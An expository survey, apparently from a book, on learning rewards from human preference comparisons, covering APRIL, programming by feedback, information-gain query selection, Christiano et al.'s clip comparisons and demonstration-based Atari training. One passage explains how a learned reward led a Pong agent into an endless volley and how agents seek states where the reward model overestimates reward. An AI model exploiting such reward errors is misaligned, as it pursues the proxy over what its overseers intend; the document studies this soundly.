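X has the higher average, but the expert would prefer it to the current best under either reward function, so the robot would learn nothing from the answer. If the robot shows Y, the expert accepts it under reward function 1 and rejects it under reward function 2. The robot then keeps either Y, worth 1.0, or the current best, worth 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Y's possible low value does little harm because the expert can reject Y.

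If the expert rejects Y, reward function 2 must be the true one, so the robot can switch to X, worth 0.6, instead of going back to the current best. Including this option, showing Y is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Viappiani and Boutilier call this value the expected posterior utility. It is the right quantity to maximise if only one question remains, but calculating it takes a lot of computation because the agent has to find the best behaviour for every possible answer to every possible question.

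They found a shortcut for the case where the agent may choose both behaviours in the question. For some models of how people answer, the pair with the highest expected utility of selection also has the highest expected posterior utility. In the example, that pair is X and Y, whose winner is worth 0.80 on average. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) gives the intuition that a good set of recommendations contains diverse items, which also make a good question. APRIL always uses the best run so far as one of the two behaviours. This loses some of the value, but the expert has to watch only one new run per question.

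Averaging over all the reward functions is impossible when w has hundreds of components, so APRIL approximates. For each candidate run it fits two ranking support vector machines, one as if the expert had preferred the candidate and one as if the expert had rejected it. Their solutions, w⁺ and w⁻, stand for all the reward functions on each side. The approximate criterion is

w⁺ · u_x / F(w⁺) + w⁻ · u_best / F(w⁻),

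averaged over several runs of the candidate policy. F now stands for the quantity that the support vector machine minimises, so an answer that fits badly with earlier ones counts for less. The first machine can give weight to clusters that only the candidate visited, which is why APRIL needs no separate novelty bonus. In an artificial ranking problem, the approximation did nearly as well as an estimate based on 10,000 sampled reward functions, but its lead over random selection shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

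Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the car in the valley and on a version of the cancer-treatment problem with continuous doses over twelve months. A program stood in for the expert and chose the treatment that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. This made every pair of treatments comparable, whereas some pairs could be incomparable in the study by Fürnkranz and colleagues. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning reached the best policy in two rounds on the cancer task and about seven on the car. APRIL matched it after 15 answers on each task, and did not require anyone who could perform the task.

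### Allowing for the expert's mistakes

If the expert errs with probability e, showing Y in the example is worth 0.75 − 0.45e and showing X is worth 0.60 − 0.10e, so Y is the better choice until the expert is wrong 43% of the time. Mistakes do more damage to the reward model than to this choice, because a learner that keeps only the reward functions consistent with every answer will discard the true one after a single error. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag began to allow for the expert's mistakes and lack of interest in *Interactive Robot Education*, and the same team's *On-board Robot Interactive Training* applied the criterion to a physical robot, the e-puck.

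The third main system, which Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) presented in *Programming by Feedback*, has an explicit model of the expert's errors. Let z be the difference in value between two runs. If |z| exceeds a threshold δ, the expert always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line to one half at z = 0. The learner does not know δ and lets it vary from one answer to the next, with all values between 0 and M equally likely. Averaging over them gives

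P(correct) = ½ + (|z| / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|)) for 0 < |z| ≤ M.

The expert is then right 67% of the time when the difference is a tenth of M, 92% when it is half of M, and always when it is M or more. A wrong answer about two similar runs therefore lowers the probability of the true reward function without ruling it out.

To choose the next demonstration, the system turns the expected utility of selection into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

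1. It draws one reward function from its current beliefs and finds the best policy for it.
2. It supposes that the expert prefers this policy's average run to the best run so far, and averages all the reward functions according to their probability under that supposition.
3. It finds the best policy for the averaged reward and returns to step 2, until the policy stops improving.

No step lowers the expected utility of selection, but the search can stop at a poor choice. In the example, a search that starts by drawing reward function 1 finds Y. If the expert preferred Y, only reward function 1 would remain, so the search stops at a value of 0.75. A search that starts by drawing reward function 2 finds X. The expert would prefer X under both reward functions, so both would remain equally likely. X would still have the higher average, so the search stops at a value of 0.60. The system therefore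 searches from ten different draws and keeps the best result.

Solving these problems requires knowing the system dynamics. Akrour and colleagues estimated the dynamics before asking the expert the first question, using 1,000 random transitions for a grid and a Nao humanoid robot, and 33,000 for a balanced pole. For a bicycle, they used a simulator. Their exploration of the dynamics was therefore undirected and ended before they began exploring the expert's preferences.

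| Task | Questions needed on average |
|---|---|
| Grid with 25 states | 30 |
| Balanced pole | 2 |
| Bicycle, least noisy setting | 15 |
| Nao reaching a target pose, 13 states | 10 |
| Nao reaching a target pose, 20 states | 24 |

The pole task took only two questions because nine features described each run and one of them measured time near the balanced position. The grid task took 30 because its features did not show which states were neighbours. Much of the saving in questions therefore depends on how the designer describes the behaviour.

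On the grid, Akrour and colleagues also varied how competent the simulated expert was and how competent the learner assumed it to be. An expert of fixed competence made more mistakes when the learner underestimated it. That learner improved more slowly and kept showing the expert poor runs of similar value, which are the hardest to compare.

### Where two plausible policies disagree

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, tried to spare the expert from watching long runs. Each question shows two short trajectories that start in the same state and, in most of their tasks, last ten steps. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the trajectory closer to what that policy would have done. It uses the answers to compute a probability distribution over the target policy's parameters,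 without a reward model, and chooses questions in one of two ways.

Query by disagreement draws a starting state and two policies from the current distribution. If the two policies would behave differently enough from that state, the expert sees one trajectory from each. If not, the algorithm draws again, which spares the expert from comparing trajectories that look almost alike.

Expected belief change generates many candidate questions and estimates how far each answer y would move the distribution over policies θ, given the data D so far:

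Σ_y P(y | D) ∫ |P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, y)| dθ.

The algorithm asks the question with the largest expected movement. It is more selective than query by disagreement but takes more computation.

On four standard tasks, choosing questions actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random. The expert was a program that compared the trajectories with those of a hand-designed policy, with some random error. Its answers therefore matched the learner's assumptions exactly, which a person's might not. The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state and a distribution of useful starting states. Choosing that distribution may draw on knowledge of the task, for instance to exclude states in which the bicycle has already crashed.

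Akrour and colleagues report that this method needed about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle, compared with 2 and 15 for their own method. The number of questions is a misleading measure of effort here, because an expert who compares fifteen pairs of ten-step trajectories watches only 300 steps, while the three runs behind two answers in programming by feedback could last 3,000 steps each.

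### Information gain when the dynamics are known

In most later robotics work, the robot has a planner or simulator that can produce a good trajectory for any reward function. It therefore needs little or no exploration to learn the system dynamics, and every question is used to learn the expert's preferences. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the criterion for choosing questions developed. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) constructed pairs of trajectories whose comparison would remove the largest volume from the set of possible reward functions. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues (2019) argued for maximising information gain instead, because it needs fewer questions and they are easier to answer.

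The information gain of a question Q with answer y is

I = H(y | Q) − E_w[H(y | w, Q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function, because the expert may be undecided. Suppose two reward functions, w₁ and w₂, are equally likely, and the robot can ask one of three questions about a trajectory A and an alternative.

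| Chance that the expert prefers A under w₁ | Chance under w₂ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The robot predicts an even split for all three questions. Volume removal scores them equally, because any answer removes half of the total weight on the two reward functions. Information gain is highest for the comparison that the expert would find easy under either reward function.

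### Learning only what the decision needs

Information gain about the reward treats all uncertainty as equally important. Lindner and colleagues argue that a robot needs a good policy, and that much of its uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect which policy it should choose. In their example, a robot that can make only four moves collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Two routes are plausible. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, while a method designed to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

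The expected total reward of a policy π is G(π) = f^π · r, where f^π lists how often the policy is expected to visit each state and r lists the rewards. The difference between two policies is therefore

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = (f^π₁ − f^π₂) · r.

If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their total rewards, as the cherry's does. The method samples plausible reward functions, finds a good policy for each, and selects the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then chooses the question with the highest information gain about that difference. The question may concern a single state, a score or a comparison, and need not show the expert either policy. The system dynamics matter because they determine how often each policy visits each state, which the method estimates from sampled trajectories.

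Lindner and colleagues chose not to maximise information about which policy is best, because doing so would require a distribution over all policies and would waste questions on telling apart policies of nearly equal value. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, their method matched or outperformed earlier methods with significantly fewer questions.

Akrour makes the same objection to choosing questions by how much the reward models disagree, and cites a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that picks random pairs from the agent's most recent trajectories. This method uses no measure of uncertainty and still outperformed the methods they compared it with. But two recent trajectories from one policy differ mainly by chance, and Akrour asks whether a person could rank them.

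Skipping these questions becomes a problem if the robot's surroundings change. If someone removes the wall in front of the pear, the robot won't know how much the person likes pears, because it never asked. Learning only what one decision requires makes sense for a robot that will stay in one place, but less so for a reward model that has to work in other environments.

### Changing the scene or the starting beliefs

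*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) aims to learn rewards that hold across environments. A delivery robot cannot ask whether someone prefers grass to gravel if none of its routes offers that choice, so CRED also designs the environments it uses for its questions.

The method samples reward functions from its current belief distribution, keeps a varied subset and plans the best trajectory for each. It then computes the information gain for every pair of trajectories. An outer search repeats this in different simulated environments, changing the road surfaces, the positions of objects on a table or the strength of the wind. The search uses Bayesian optimisation to choose environment settings where the predicted information gain is high or still uncertain. The expert then sees the most informative pair found in any environment.

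With ten simulated users per task, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a table and 0.906 for the delivery robot. A version that asked about the policy for its average reward estimate levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the environment search or the sampling of hypothetical rewards made learning slower or less accurate. On the delivery task, however, random routes in random environments did about as well as CRED. Those routes did not have to reach the destination, so they covered more varied terrain.

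Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the environment fixed and change what the robot believes before it asks its first question. The robot has already seen demonstrations, but the teacher may have attended to some aspects of the task and neglected others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop every time but give little thought to its distance from people. If the robot assumes that everything in these demonstrations is deliberate, it must use its first questions to correct false beliefs.

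The method sorts features into three groups. For features the robot learned well from the demonstrations, it keeps the learned weights. For neglected features, it discards what was learned from the demonstrations and assumes nothing about the weights. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, it assumes weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by ordinary information gain leads the robot to ask about them. The robot can also tell the expert which features to focus on.

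In simulations of two robot-arm tasks, the behaviour ranked highest earned 13.0% more reward with the corrected beliefs than with standard information gain after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. If the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started worse off. Explanations helped early on, but later they could hold learning back. For example, an expert who attends only to the distance from people gives no information about how to weigh that against the distance from the laptop.

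### Information gain for neural reward models

Programming by feedback requires solving many reinforcement learning problems before each question, which is impractical with deep networks because solving just one can take hours or days. Deep methods therefore usually choose among trajectories the agent has already produced, often by ensemble disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues did. Akrour estimates that deep methods need more than 500 answers, far more than the earlier methods that designed each question.

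Computing information gain is also difficult with a neural reward model, because it requires samples from the distribution of plausible networks. Between two hidden layers of 64 units there are 4,096 weights, and a table of how their uncertainties are related would have nearly 17 million entries. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the weights θ to a much smaller space,

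θ = Az + θ₀,

where θ₀ is a starting network, A is a fixed matrix and z has only 200 components. The corresponding table for z has 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking unknown quantities from noisy measurements, updates the estimate of z and its uncertainty. It uses only the latest answer and doesn't retrain on the old ones.

With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, this method predicted synthetic labels at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. Three selection criteria were tested: information gain, disagreement and the entropy of the predicted answer. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods, so the disappointing record of active selection may be partly due to the choice of criterion.

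Zhou and Biyik then used the reward models to train policies on fixed sets of recorded trajectories. The policies performed about equally well whichever method produced the reward model, and they did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. This fits Lindner and colleagues' argument that a more accurate reward model is useful only where it changes the policy.

### When people answer

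Akrour notes that little is known about how well simulated users match real ones. The two robotics projects from 2026 also ran studies with people.

Tung and colleagues recruited 25 participants, who answered six questions for each task and method. The table gives the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards.

| Method | Carrying coffee over a table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
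| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Policy for the average reward estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random trajectories on the table task. Participants also found its questions easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random trajectories and 5 for the average-reward policy. The random routes that had done so well in the delivery simulation were harder for people to judge. However, the experimenters told participants what to want, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. The study shows that people could convey an assigned objective in six answers, but working out their own may be harder.

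Merker and colleagues tested 12 participants, also with assigned objectives and ten questions per task. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The robot was given the identity of the neglected feature, so the results do not include the effect of errors in identifying it. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

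Zhou and Biyik tried their method on labels from many crowd workers, but none of the five methods predicted these labels well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, since their method assumes that all the labels come from one person with one reward function.

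## Christiano et al. (2017): comparing short clips while the agent trains

By 2017, deep neural networks could learn to play Atari games from screen images, as long as the game supplied a score. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, withheld the score and had people compare short video clips of the agent's behaviour instead. They tried this on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, which were far more complex than anything an agent had learned from human preferences before.

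The basic approach follows Akrour and colleagues. The form of the questions closely follows Wilson and colleagues, who had already used short clips. Wirth and Fürnkranz are cited only in a list of earlier work.

The main novelty was scale. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model, where earlier methods had relied on hand-made features. People answered the queries, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, whereas Wilson and colleagues had used a program. Unlike Akrour's method, this one used short clips, which kept the human time manageable at the larger scale. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time.

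They also did not use a simulator that can start in any state, so the two clips in a question almost never begin in the same situation. One can look better only because the agent was already in a good position. They instructed contractors to ignore how the agent had got there and judge only what happened in the clip.

### Three processes at once

The system splits the usual loop into three processes that run side by side:

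1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. The reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded trajectories and sends them to a person for comparison.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the person's answers.

The person compares trajectories from the policy, their answers train the reward model, and the updated reward model trains the policy. These processes run asynchronously, so the agent can keep playing during the few seconds a person needs for each answer.

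The expert can choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The system discards "can't tell" answers, so a pair that the expert finds incomparable doesn't affect the reward model.

Because the reward model keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards before. For the robots they used TRPO, which, like Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's 2016 method, relies on a limit on each policy update to keep behaviour varied. That limit may not preserve enough variety when the reward changes, so they raised the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random, and adjusted no other setting.

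Questions come fastest at the start. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons, or 175 out of 700, concern an untrained policy that acts at random. After T frames of training, the rate of questions has fallen to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

of its initial value, which is a half after two million frames and a quarter after six million. On the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons concern a random policy, and the rate then takes about five million frames to halve. The Atari reward model also makes 200 passes over its first answers before the policy starts to learn. Otherwise an untrained reward model might push the policy into bad behaviour that it could not unlearn. The early questions provide a usable objective, and the later ones cover situations that the agent reaches only after it has improved.

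The Atari reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run with 5,500 answers it no longer uses the first 2,500. Those answers are still correct, but they are about behaviour from much earlier in training and, if kept, would outnumber the answers about what the agent does now.

### Fitting the reward model

The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model with one change. People who compare hundreds of clips sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the better clip is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, and half of those will be right by luck. If the first clip's total reward exceeds the second's by g, the chance that the person picks the first clip becomes

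P = 0.9 / [1 + exp(−g)] + 0.05.

For a gap of 4, the adjusted model gives a probability of 0.93, compared with 0.98 under the plain Bradley-Terry model, and no gap can raise it above 0.95. The change matters most when someone makes a mistake on an easy pair. If the reward model predicts a gap of 10 and the person picks the wrong clip, the loss is 10.0 under the plain model and 3.0 under the adjusted one, so the mistake distorts the fit much less. Akrour's 2014 system instead assumed that the expert never errs once the difference is large enough.

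The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. Each network also has a validation set of about 37% of the data. The system adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which limits how much a network can memorise individual answers.

The system normalises each of the three networks' outputs separately before averaging them, so that a network with larger outputs does not dominate. The rewards that reach the policy have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. On the Atari games, this let the team keep the training settings that worked with the real score.

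Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) how faulty normalisation of rewards and pixel data caused a couple of months of failed training runs. The reward model predicted preferences accurately throughout. Rahtz later corrected an error in dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. This stopped the agent from learning, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is therefore not enough to show that a policy can learn from it.

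### Removing clues about the goal

Many simulators end a run when the agent fails, for example when a robot falls over. An agent can learn something about the goal from these endings even if it never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings so that people's answers would be the only guidance. In the robotics tasks, the run continues after a fall, and a penalty replaces the ending, which the agent has to learn about. In the Atari games, the agent receives no signal when it loses a life or when a game ends, so it experiences one continuous game. The team also blacked out the on-screen score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

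These changes also make one ambiguity in the reward model harmless. Comparisons of equal-length clips still can't show whether the reward includes a constant bonus per step, but when the agent can't end a run, that bonus adds the same amount to every policy's total.

The robotics tasks normally penalise strong motor forces. Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty because a person watching a clip can't see the forces.

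### Choosing clips by disagreement

The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it will show. In the published version, these pairs come from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network in the ensemble predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the system shows the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

| Predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip | Average | Variance |
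|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The ensemble's average prediction is an even split for both pairs, so a rule based only on the average would not distinguish between them. But the variance for the upper pair is 64 times that for the lower pair. Networks trained on nearly the same answers predict opposite preferences for the upper pair, so the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. For the lower pair, the networks rate the two clips as about equally good.

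The disagreement rule resembles one that Christian Daniel and colleagues used in 2014. It is much simpler to compute than the expected value of an answer, which Akrour's criterion estimates and Christiano and colleagues call the ideal, but it does not measure whether the answer would change what the agent does.

### Robots, games and a backflip

The contractors judged by written rules, so the experiments tested whether people could convey a goal they had been given, not whether they could work out their own. For the one-legged robot Hopper, for example, the rule was to prefer the clip where it moved further to the right and to use its height to break ties. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

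On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable. Depending on the task, a human label was anywhere from half as useful as a synthetic one to equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. The published version adds that differences in the scale of the rewards or in the entropy bonus could also explain the result.

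On the four-legged Ant, people's answers worked significantly better than synthetic labels. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved to be useful guidance. The true reward included a similar hand-made bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The Atari games were harder, and Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers for each. With synthetic labels, the results compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score as follows.

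| Games | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Improved substantially, but never matched |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was from the real score |

On most games, human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels. Often 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other about the same run, and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated their answers on narrow stretches of the agent's behaviour.

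The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback*, by three members of the team (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), names Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all". For Breakout, this presumably refers to training on human answers, because agents trained on synthetic labels scored 20 there, or 50 with enough labels.

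Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs. The difference between human and synthetic labels on any one task could therefore be partly luck. When Rahtz repeated a run that had succeeded on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings worked only one time in three.

The team also taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed, and this time its own members gave the answers. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers. In Enduro, a racing game in which players normally score by overtaking, an agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 answers, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

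OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips amount to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of that experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, combining backward rotation, height and two other terms, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant. No true reward is available here to measure elegance, so the comparison depends on how the two videos look.

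Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing and that 5,000 answers, about five hours of work, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers much further would save little. This calculation applies to tasks that anyone can judge after a few minutes of practice, but five hours of a physician's time would cost far more.

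### When the questions stop early

Christiano and colleagues tested whether questions have to continue during training by asking all of them at the beginning. The agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they repeated the same movements in an endless volley.

A simplified version of the game shows how this can happen. Suppose that early in training the agent misses most balls and never wins a point. From the expert's answers, the reward model learns to give a miss a low reward, say −1, and a return a higher one, say 0. No clip has shown a won point, so suppose the model gives that 0 as well. Later the agent learns to keep a steady volley going, earning 0 for each return. Winning the point also earns 0 but brings a new ball into play. If the agent misses one new ball in twenty, winning is worth −0.05 on average,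 counting only the next ball. The endless volley is therefore the best policy under the learned reward. Under the real score, winning would be worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

The expert's answers were all correct, but more answers of the same kind would not help, because 10,000 clips of a beginner may still not include a won point. As the policy improves, it visits different states, and the early answers give little information about them. Leike and colleagues add that the reward model can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations. The agent is then likely to seek out those situations, since it is trying to maximise the predicted reward.

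Asking questions throughout training corrects such errors because the agent's new behaviour appears in the next clips. A person who sees a volley next to a won point can say which is better. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback throughout reinforcement learning rather than only beforehand. Their experiment varied only the timing of the questions, so it is more direct evidence for this than Wirth's finding that extra questions per round did not help.

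Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in methods that keep asking but draw their clips from a store of all the agent's past behaviour. In a simple navigation task, most of the clips chosen at random or by disagreement showed places that the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned faster when asked-about clips were instead chosen at random from recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues used a program to answer the questions, so their results don't resolve Akrour's doubt about whether people could rank such pairs.

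On six simulated walking and running tasks, their full method clearly outperformed two others that chose questions by disagreement, given the same number of answers. Some of that gain came from other changes, such as training more often on recent experience. But when they changed only the source of the questions, drawing 20% or 50% of them from the full store instead of the ten or so most recent trajectories, performance declined.

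Hu and colleagues point out that methods like Christiano et al.'s avoid this problem because they already ask about recent behaviour. But such methods need much more interaction with the system, since each policy update uses only new trajectories. Reusing old trajectories reduces the interaction needed, but the designer then has to make sure that the questions still cover recent behaviour.

### Does disagreement find useful questions?

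Christiano and colleagues also compared their disagreement rule with random selection, and on some tasks the rule made the results worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), a group that included some of the same researchers, dropped the rule in their follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They report that it was no better than random selection and slowed updates to the reward model.

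Hu and colleagues attribute such disappointing results to asking about behaviour the agent no longer shows. That can explain the failures of methods that keep a large store of old trajectories. It less convincingly explains the results of the original system, which took its candidate clips from the latest behaviour and still did worse on some tasks when it chose among them by disagreement.

The rule itself may be at fault. Zhou and Biyik call ensemble disagreement the most common way to choose questions by uncertainty. They tested it on a fixed pool of recorded clips, where no changing policy could make the questions outdated, and still found information gain more reliable. When questions were chosen by information gain, an ensemble of five networks learned clearly faster than it did from random questions. An ensemble can therefore help choose questions, but the variance of its predictions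 may be a poor way to do so. With answers from many crowd workers, however, choosing questions by information gain did not beat random selection for any of the five methods.

Disagreement has worked better as a way of deciding whether to ask at all. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses it this way for language models. For each prompt, the model writes 20 new replies, and every network in an ensemble votes for the reply it scores highest. The system asks for a preference between two replies if the votes are widely split, and uses the ensemble's prediction if they mostly agree. The language model trains on both the predictions and the preferences that were actually given, but the ensemble trains only on the latter.

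The networks' votes can split either because the preference is still unknown or because the replies are nearly equal, and votes alone don't show which. Networks that predict 0.55 and 0.45, for example, vote differently even though both predictions are close to an even split. *AERO* therefore discards a pair if the average entropy of the networks' predictions exceeds 0.6, where an even split has an entropy of 0.69. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average entropy of 0.45, so the pair is kept, while predictions of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45 have an average entropy of 0.69, so the pair is discarded.

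In tests on two small language models, this approach achieved higher win rates than three methods that collect feedback on every prompt, for the same number of questions. The lead was smallest over the strongest of the three, which also uses an ensemble to choose its replies. A reward model gave all the answers, so the tests don't show how well the approach works when people answer inconsistently.

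### Clips, frames and scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested different forms of question. On the robotics tasks, asking people to compare single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of answers. The reward model learned more per question from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening, so very short clips saved them little effort. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team chose the shortest length at which this held.

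*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, supports this emphasis on clip length. With a fixed number of questions, the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more than choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, which brought only a modest gain over random selection.

Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model on scores, using the true total reward of each clip, instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, even though a score contains more information than a choice between two clips. Rewards in those tasks varied widely in size, which made the exact totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better. Wirth had found that knowing the exact strength of each preference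 helped a little, but that experiment used simple tasks and a table of values instead of a deep network. People were also more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, which was the team's main reason for using comparisons.

### Exploration by chance

The system used disagreement, its measure of the reward model's uncertainty, to choose which clips a person saw, but not to send the agent towards situations where the reward model was uncertain. Exploration was undirected and relied on the entropy bonus to keep the policy's actions varied. For example, if a Pong agent never won a point by chance, the system would have no clip of a won point to show the expert.

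The results on Enduro show this limit and one way around it. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the real score and synthetic labels computed from it give the agent almost nothing to learn from. But even a random driver sometimes gets closer to the car in front, and the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing. The agent could therefore improve before it had overtaken anyone, and it ended up with better results than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score.

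*PB²* (2025) tested whether an agent's behaviour would vary more if it followed different members of an ensemble of reward models, and found that the members soon became too similar to make much difference. It instead trains a population of policies and explicitly rewards them for behaving differently from each other. In its experiments, this gave the expert pairs that were easier to tell apart, and the reward model learned more from a limited number of answers.

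## Atari demonstrations and PEBBLE: exploring before the expert is asked

An expert can judge only what the agent does, and most clips of an untrained agent show similar failures, so the first answers contain little information. Suppose a program stands in for the expert and prefers the clip with the higher game score, one clip in 20 scores, and every scoring clip earns the same number of points. Then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of random pairs differ in score, so 500 questions produce about 48 clear preferences. If only one clip in 10,000 scores, 500 questions have about a 10% chance of producing at least one.

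The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is close to the second case. A player has to climb ladders and avoid hazards to reach a key before scoring anything, and an agent that acts at random almost never reaches it. The agent needs better behaviour to show the expert, which it can get from demonstrations or from a period of exploration without a goal.

### Starting from demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up to Christiano et al.'s experiments, the team combined recordings of a skilled player with comparisons of short clips. Training has seven steps:

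1. The player records between three and nine runs of the game.
2. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
3. The policy plays, and the expert compares 500 random pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play.
4. As an option, the system pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 labels without asking anyone.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels.
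6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
7. The policy plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted reward. The expert then compares random clips from this play, and the reward model trains again. This step repeats 500 times.

The pairs are random because choosing them by ensemble disagreement had not improved results. The policy learns by a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action and can reuse stored experience. The demonstrations influence the policy throughout training because they stay in the store permanently and an extra term in the loss keeps the value of the player's action above the values of the alternatives.

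The team used six games from the earlier study (BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert and Seaquest) and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the labels were synthetic.

With preferences alone, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye under any schedule, and more labels did not help on Hero. Demonstrations improved performance on all three games and on Qbert. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single run, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as the full set.

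The table compares the player's average score with the scores of agents that had the demonstrations, the automatic labels from step 4 and the full schedule. The last column is for agents that learned from the demonstrations and the real score.

| Game | Player | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
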